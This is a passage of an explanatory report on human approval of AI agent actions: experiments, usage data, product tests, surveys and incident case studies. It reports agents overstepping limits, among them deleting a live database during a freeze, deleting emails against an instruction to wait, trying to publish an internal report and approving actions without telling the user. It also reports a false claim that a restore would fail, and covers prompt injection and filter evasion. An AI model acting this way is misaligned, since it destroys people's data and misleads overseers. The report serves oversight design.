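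| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a linked summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

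Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Adding the exact details, such as the file and recipient, was especially time-efficient. It was associated with a drop of nearly 12 points in harmful approvals and about seven more seconds per decision.

The linked summary is less certain to help. After adjustment, volunteers who saw it approved harmful requests 7.9 percentage points less often than those who saw the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. The estimated drop in approvals of harmless requests was also uncertain. Hossain and colleagues hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and only 20 people used each screen.

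Their linked screen follows four principles:

- **The user's restriction:** quote it exactly, so that the approver doesn't have to remember it.
- **The exact action:** take the tool, file and recipient from the system's own record, and check again if any of them changes after the review.
- **The combined consequence:** state what the action would do in light of earlier steps. For example, "this file came from raw invoice rows, and sending it would give those rows to the auditor".
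- **The evidence:** link each claim to the events behind it, and show any gaps in the record.

The summary states the consequence but doesn't label it a violation, so the approver decides whether it is one. The approver must still trust the software that traced the file's origins. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead people, and recommend an experiment that deliberately shows them faulty summaries. The summary didn't help when a violation depended on several intermediate steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the summary.

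A clearer screen can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and reports that participants found errors faster and felt more confident but were not meaningfully more accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy most closely when they had the linked summary.

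Better approval screens take longer to read, so they work best when there are fewer requests. The support agent described earlier made 111 approval requests a day under the RMACD table, 100 of them to open routine tickets. At the median times in this experiment, the approver would need about 30 minutes a day with the short description and about an hour with the linked summary. If the agent could open tickets without approval, the remaining 11 requests would take about six minutes with the linked summary.

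*Let the Agent Do It?*, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends making it clear whether an action is reversible. It also recommends letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. Without that option, an agent refused permission to delete a folder might ask to empty it instead, and the approver would have to notice that this amounts to the same thing.

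*When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents usually finish a task before the user inspects the result, but the 48 participants in its experiment preferred to confirm progress at points along the way. An early check could stop an agent from building on a mistake, though this preference doesn't prove that people catch more errors by checking earlier.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

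| | Anthropic | Yan, per-action approval | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | A coding study, with prompts along the way | Supervising an assistant | Judging requests |
| Harmful requests | One per session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Type of harm | A clearly dangerous command | Actions the user didn't request | Breaches of a stated restriction |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 59.6% | 45.0% to 75.8%, depending on the screen |

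People missed Anthropic's dangerous commands most often, even though these should have been the easiest to recognise. A likely reason is that Anthropic's testers paid less attention, because they had other work to do and each prompt interrupted it. In the other two experiments, judging the agent's actions was the whole job, and the sessions were short, at about 11 minutes in Yan's and about 20 in Hossain and colleagues'.

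Rarity probably contributed too, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which detection was worse when 2% of images contained a target than when half did. When targets were rare, participants became less willing to report one and finished their searches sooner.

Approvers might behave the same way when harmful requests are rare. With the linked summary, volunteers refused about 14% of harmless requests. If they kept refusing at that rate when only one request in 1,000 was harmful, they would make about 190 refusals for each harmful action they stopped. An approver who got 189 complaints from colleagues for each success would soon start approving almost everything. Catch rates are therefore likely to be lower in ordinary work than in an experiment where half the requests are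 harmful.

The rarity of bad requests doesn't explain every difference, however. Yan's automated-review group blocked slightly less overreach than the per-action approval group, even though overreach made up seven of its ten prompts, compared with seven of 18 under per-action approval. The type of action mattered more within this experiment. Under per-action approval, people approved the call to the airport 88% of the time, but the public post about their travels only 21%.

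Anthropic's figure is probably the closest of the three for an approver who answers prompts in the middle of other work and rarely sees a harmful one. The results of Hossain and colleagues are more relevant to someone whose job is to judge a few important requests with good information, though their rates need lowering to account for how rare harmful requests are.

A company can measure its own approvers the way Anthropic did, rather than rely on either figure. It could occasionally plant harmful-looking requests that the software would never carry out, and count how many its staff refuse. With 200 planted requests, the measured catch rate would usually be within about seven percentage points of the true one. Airports do something similar by adding fake threats to X-ray images.

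Planted requests might also keep approvers alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve the search for rare targets. The only one that worked was giving people bursts of frequent targets with feedback on their answers. It also increased false alarms, so the company should track how many harmless requests its approvers refuse.

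Shorter shifts could also help. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* reports that even experienced, motivated analysts can start to miss threats within 20 minutes. These analysts watch a continuous stream of alerts, which is more demanding than answering an occasional prompt but similar to approving requests for a large group of agents.

### Levels that nobody has tested directly

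These experiments cover ordinary approval. No published experiment appears to test the notification level. Such a test would have to measure whether people read the alert, recognise the harm and repair it in time. The same questions apply to the logged level, where the delay is longer.

The closest evidence concerns people checking an agent's finished work rather than approving its actions. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, even though their success at finding defects varied widely.

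*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) compared an ordinary agent with one that let people inspect and change each step, and reported that its 16 participants found errors that a review at the end would have missed. But finding a subtle error in a large piece of work is harder than noticing that an agent has deleted the wrong folder. A notice about a single action might therefore work better than these studies suggest, if it doesn't arrive among hundreds of others.

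There also seems to be no direct test of elevated approval with agents, but the long use of second checks in hospitals and airports gives some idea of what to expect. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched images for rare targets, either alone or as one of two inspectors working in sequence. The second inspector spent significantly less time searching when the first one's marks were visible, but neither inspector reduced their effort when the marks were hidden. In both cases, pairs found more targets than people working alone.

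A second approver should therefore decide before seeing the first approver's answer. Seeing the first answer might do more harm in an approval system than in Cymek's experiment, where the inspectors didn't know each other. Cymek cites interviews with hospital staff, which found that people checking medication may defer to a more senior colleague. If a manager approves a request first, a junior employee may be reluctant to refuse it.

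The benefit of a second check may also be modest. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a comparison in which errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 medications with one checker to 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29%. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, two signatures don't guarantee two independent checks, because nurses sometimes confirm each other's work together. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available colleague also lead them to skip the second check. A company that requires two approvers should expect the same pressures, particularly if it does so for six of the twenty cells in its matrix.

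## Records from deployed agents: usage, surveys and incidents

Records from deployed agents show what people do in their own work, without the harmful requests that experimenters plant. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of permission prompts for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may well be true, since testers in its experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but the approval rate alone can't prove it. For example, users might refuse 3% of harmless prompts because they would rather do the job another way. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a user who catches every harmful action would then refuse about 31 prompts in 1,000 and a user who catches none would refuse about 30, so both would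 approve about 97%.

The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that users read plans more carefully either. A plan covers many actions, so the user has more to object to. A user with an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step would reject 39% of 16-step plans without reading any step more carefully.

Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in its earlier article on auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, so refusals have since fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, but better models or a change in which actions trigger a prompt could also explain the drop.

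### Users who turn the prompts off

Permission settings are better evidence than approval rates because they record a user's decision not to review at all. As of June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python that can run almost any code. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

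Other users skip the prompts without writing a rule. In all, 62% of users had turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

A rule that allows Python could undo most of an RMACD table, because it can make every cell automatic for the files the agent can reach. A company that relies on approval cells should check whether its staff can write such rules, and allow only administrators to do so.

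These users are mostly programmers, who can often restore earlier versions of their code. People supervising an agent with payroll access might be slower to turn off its prompts, but they would face the same temptation if most of the prompts were about routine actions.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with automated review in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, only from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 0 meant a reversible change, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 was comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 was irreversible harm to the whole company.

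Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% for automated review. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These users were not randomly assigned to manual or automated review, so the sessions may have differed in other ways. People may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, such as changes to a live database, and use automated review for routine coding. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review were equally good.

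The percentages also leave out sessions that the safety systems didn't flag. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 automated ones. The published percentages would then mean 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with automated review, so automated review would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. This would happen if the systems flagged automated sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

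Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from actions that nobody reviewed, because a user's broad rules let matching commands run without a prompt. Auto mode suspends those rules. If this explains much of the gap between the two modes, a company could get part of auto mode's benefit by removing the rules.

The comparison agrees with Anthropic's controlled experiment, so automated review is probably safer than manual prompts as programmers actually use them. The size of the difference is far less certain. A better test would randomly assign users to one or the other, count the harm in all their sessions, and have people check a sample of the model's grades.

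### The controls in five commercial agents

Even a careful user can only review what a product shows. Michael and Roesner tested the permission controls of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They used new accounts and, where the product allowed it, gave each agent access to a test email account or a local folder. They asked for simple tasks under every available setting, then revoked the access and checked whether the agent had lost it.

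| Agent | Control available to the user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | A model sometimes approved actions under "Needs approval" without telling the user |
| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Approval for access to a folder | Users couldn't revoke the access within the app |
| ChatGPT chat mode | Approval for every action that a permission covers | Users couldn't approve anything in advance |
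| ChatGPT agent mode, which controls a remote browser | No permission settings for the browser | The agent could open Gmail without asking |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Approval by the user, or an automated reviewer that the user can turn on | The automated reviewer covered every tool in the session or none |

The hidden review in the Claude chatbot is the most serious of these problems for a permission matrix. Michael and Roesner set creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but the agent created a draft without asking. The browser's log marked the request as needing no approval. They reproduced the problem at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Because the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", users had no way to guarantee a prompt.

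An unsent draft does little harm. But if a company had used "Needs approval" to implement the approval level of its matrix, a model would have been approving actions that the matrix required a person to approve. The company should therefore test some actions that should trigger a prompt before deployment, as well as those the software should block.

Claude Cowork has a different fault, which makes it hard to grant permission temporarily. A new session starts without the old permissions, but users can reopen the old session from the app's history with its permissions intact. Michael and Roesner found no way to remove a permission permanently except through the operating system, where possible, or by uninstalling the app.

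None of the settings they describe depends on data sensitivity, so a company couldn't reproduce RMACD's columns with these settings alone. The test covered only a few tasks, and the products change quickly. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on several plans.

### What organisations report

Surveys cover a wider range of companies than Claude Code's records, but they depend on what managers know and choose to report. Illumio, which sells security software, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of them let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier.

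The 70% would include a company that sensibly stopped requiring approval for opening routine tickets, so the figure doesn't show that the companies were reckless. The answers about records are more worrying. Although 84% of respondents said they could see how their AI systems access data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, 76% had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year:

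- 35% had received advice from AI that would have put their security at risk if they had taken it.
- 26% said an agent or AI tool had connected to systems without security approval.
- 24% said AI had accessed data it shouldn't have reached.
- 24% said AI had taken or triggered an unauthorised action.

The 76% overstates actual harm because it includes bad advice that people may have ignored. The last three figures could be too low, since about half the organisations can't audit everything their agents do. Illumio has a commercial interest in the result, because its products limit what systems can connect to.

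Only 25% of respondents named a defined list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Yet 69% said that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara suggests that companies put off writing the rules until they understand a new agent better, and then rarely write them. A published table such as RMACD's could help by giving companies at least a first draft.

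Other surveys suggest more caution. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without human approval. This is compatible with Illumio's 70%. If both figures held for the same group of companies, at least 47% would be letting AI do things that used to need approval while hesitating to let it act alone. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate survey of 3,600 decision-makers, which found that over half had AI that could act on its own.

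Many agents also seem to have more access than their jobs require. Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, another security company. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% enforced least privilege, so at least 61% were confident without enforcing it. Those who did not enforce least privilege rely on broad standing permissions, which Cequence says they review periodically, rarely or never.

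In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their intended permissions. Part of the reason may be that companies issue agents credentials that allow more access than intended. An agent with a database administrator's password can delete records even if no one meant it to, and a written permission matrix won't prevent that unless the company enforces it.

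### 290 reports of damaged files and leaked secrets

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 are from GitHub, and the rest are from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The study excludes duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

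The collection contains 290 reports, of which 158 describe incidents with confirmed harm, 49 describe demonstrated attacks and 83 describe weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. People analyzed 100 of the reports to define the categories. An agent then labeled all 290, and people reviewed its labels.

Among the incidents and attacks, 44% involved writing to or overwriting files, 39% involved deletion, and 17% involved leaked secrets. RMACD's table requires a person's approval for every change and deletion it doesn't prohibit, so it covers the two largest groups fairly well. It is weaker on leaks, because an agent never has to wait for approval before reading a secret.

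The causes overlap, because several things often had to go wrong together.

| Where the problem arose | Reports | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 168 | Wrong action (130), failure to follow instructions (56), prompt injection (21) |
| The software around the model | 218 | Failed safeguards (147), rigid policies (130) |
| The user's review | 105 | Automatic approval of everything (80), uninformative prompts (31) |

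Missing or inadequate user review played a part in 36% of the reports. In 80 of these 105 cases, the agent acted without prompting the user for approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information, and six cases involved both problems. For example, one prompt was for the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but would have run whatever code was in that file.

Failures in the surrounding software were twice as common as failures of review. In 77 reports, restrictions covered the agent's built-in tools but not its shell. If enforcement has this gap, marking a cell of the matrix "prohibited" gives no more protection than marking it "automatic".

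Recovery records can help in choosing between notification and approval. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. Of the users whose awareness was known, 83% noticed the harm immediately, so they would have learned little from a notice. A notice would be more useful to the rest, who found out late or never. Many of the cases that users never noticed were leaks of passwords and similar secrets, which a prompt notice could give them time to replace.

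A collection of reports like this can't show how often agents cause harm. Coding agents have millions of users, and nobody knows how many tasks those users ran or how many accidents they didn't report. The study has 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor, another coding tool. This difference doesn't show that Claude Code is more dangerous, because it may have more users, or users who are more likely to report faults in public.

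Case reports also contain little about the harm that oversight prevented, because few people publish an account of a bad request they refused. If approvers had stopped nine of every ten harmful deletions, the collection might contain only the tenth, and approval would look useless. A company can avoid this bias in its own records by logging every tool call, including those that a person refused or the software blocked.

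### Five incidents and their cells

Individual cases are more useful for finding which part of a system failed. The table below places five of them in the RMACD matrix. The data classes are estimates because the published accounts don't describe how the data was labeled.

| Incident | Cell | Level | Would the level have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Replit agent deleted a live database | Delete, confidential | Elevated approval | Very probably |
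| An OpenClaw agent deleted over 200 emails | Delete, confidential | Elevated approval | Very probably |
| A Cursor agent deleted 90% of a project | Delete, internal | Elevated approval | Probably, if the user couldn't turn it off |
| Meta's support tool let strangers reset Instagram passwords | Change, restricted | Prohibited | Yes, but it would also have blocked legitimate users |
| A Claude agent tried to publish an internal report | Add, public | Notification | No |

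#### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. The agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. It did this during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to production systems.

The freeze evidently didn't block the agent's commands. An enforcement point that held the deletion for approval would very probably have saved the database, because Lemkin had already made clear that he wanted no changes. Mislabeling the deletion as a change wouldn't have mattered here, because RMACD requires elevated approval for both operations on confidential data.

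The agent also had more access than it needed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that the company had begun to separate development and production automatically "to prevent this categorically". For an agent that only does development work, this separation is a better safeguard than requiring approval, because it doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt correctly.

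The agent replied that restoring the database wouldn't work, but Lemkin restored it by hand. At the notification level, staff who receive a notice about a harmful action should therefore test the backup themselves before accepting the agent's account of what they can recover.

#### The safety researcher's inbox

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost more than 200 emails to an OpenClaw agent in February 2026. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete but told it "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026) reports that the same arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox.

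The larger inbox seems to have caused the failure. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so agent software condenses a long session when it nears the limit. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the deletions to this process, which removed the instruction to wait. The study of 290 reports found 28 cases in which agents lost instructions this way. A rule in an enforcement point still applies however long the session gets, while even a better model can't follow an instruction that is no longer in its input.

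An ordinary approval request would have been enough here, because Yue was expecting to be asked and would almost certainly have refused. But a separate prompt for each of 200 emails would have encouraged reflexive approval. A single request listing all the emails would have been easier to judge, but RMACD's table doesn't specify how to group actions.

Yue also couldn't stop the agent from a phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. None of the six levels includes a way to stop an agent mid-task. A company should add a remote stop, particularly for agents that can take hundreds of actions within minutes.

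#### The project that lost its delete protection

One report in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a Cursor user who turned off delete protection, a safeguard that the software enforced, so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The user's decision was reasonable for the original task, but the permission remained in force after the reason for it had gone. An exception limited to the duplicate files, or one that expired when the task ended, would have prevented most of the loss. In a company, the user would ideally have had to ask an administrator for the exception, which would also have been a chance to check that the project had a backup.

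#### Instagram accounts and the missing email check

In the spring of 2026, attackers used Meta's AI support tool to take over Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker used a connection that appeared to come from near the victim's home, asked for a password reset and opened a chat with the support assistant. The attacker then told the assistant to link the account to a new email address, and the assistant sent that address a code for resetting the password. The defaced accounts included the one for the Obama White House.

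Meta reported that the breach affected 20,225 people in its notice to the Office of the Maine Attorney General (*Data Breach Notices*, 2026). The breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it 44 days later, on 31 May. The true number may be lower. In its *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta described the state's count of 37 as an upper bound because some of the resets may have been legitimate.

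Meta said in its letter that the support tool itself worked as intended. Because of a bug in separate code, the system didn't check whether the email address matched the one on the account. The main fault was therefore outside the model, and comparing the two addresses would have been a better safeguard than even a model that recognised every trick.

RMACD's table would have stopped the attack only by making the tool nearly useless. An address that can receive a password reset works much like a credential, so a cautious company would label it restricted, and the table prohibits agents from changing restricted data. If the company labeled it confidential, a senior person would have to approve every recovery. No service with so many users could do that, so the company would probably lower the oversight required in that cell and lose the protection.

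This action needed a condition, such as "send a reset link only to an address already on the account". A matrix cell can't express that because it sets a level of oversight and doesn't test the details of a request. Human approval might not have helped either, unless the approver's screen showed the registered address beside the requested one. The attackers couldn't log in to accounts that used two-factor authentication.

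#### The report that nearly became public

The fifth incident is a near miss at Anthropic. A Claude agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

This is a failure of the table itself. Adding public data and moving internal data each require only a notification. Software that enforced RMACD's levels perfectly would have let the agent publish the report and notified somebody afterwards. With label propagation, publishing the report would require approval, because a copy of an internal report would still count as internal.

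Personal data can leak through the same gap. Michael and Roesner cite a September 2026 story in *The Guardian* about Meta's Muse agent, which gave out a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to the house. RMACD's table requires only a log entry when an agent reads a confidential address. Whether anyone had to approve the message would depend on which row the company had chosen for sending messages and how it had labeled this one.

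### Faults that call for different repairs

Anthropic describes two other internal near misses. In one, an agent tried to stop programs across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a cluster of computers runs software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The table requires elevated approval for deleting internal data, so a person would have had to approve the request. However, the request would fall in the same cell as deleting a single temporary file, so the approver's screen would have to show the size of the request.

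In the other near miss, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Granting a role counts as an addition or a change, both of which require approval for internal data, but an approver who saw only "add a role" might have agreed. The more basic fault is that the agent's credentials apparently allowed it to grant administrative control. Limiting them to billing roles would have prevented the mistake.

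Wrong labels are harder to find in these accounts. The clearest examples involve operations rather than data. In 52 of the 290 reports, filters checked a command's wording and missed its effect. For instance, attackers added options that made approved commands write files or run other code. If a matrix labeled such a command as a read, stricter levels for changes and deletions wouldn't help.

Errors in data labels may be just as common but less visible, because many of the public reports concern individual programmers, who rarely classify their files. Anyone investigating an incident inside a company should record both the label the enforcement point used and the correct one. Otherwise, a mislabeled file could look like a fault in the table, and the company might tighten a cell that was already strict enough.
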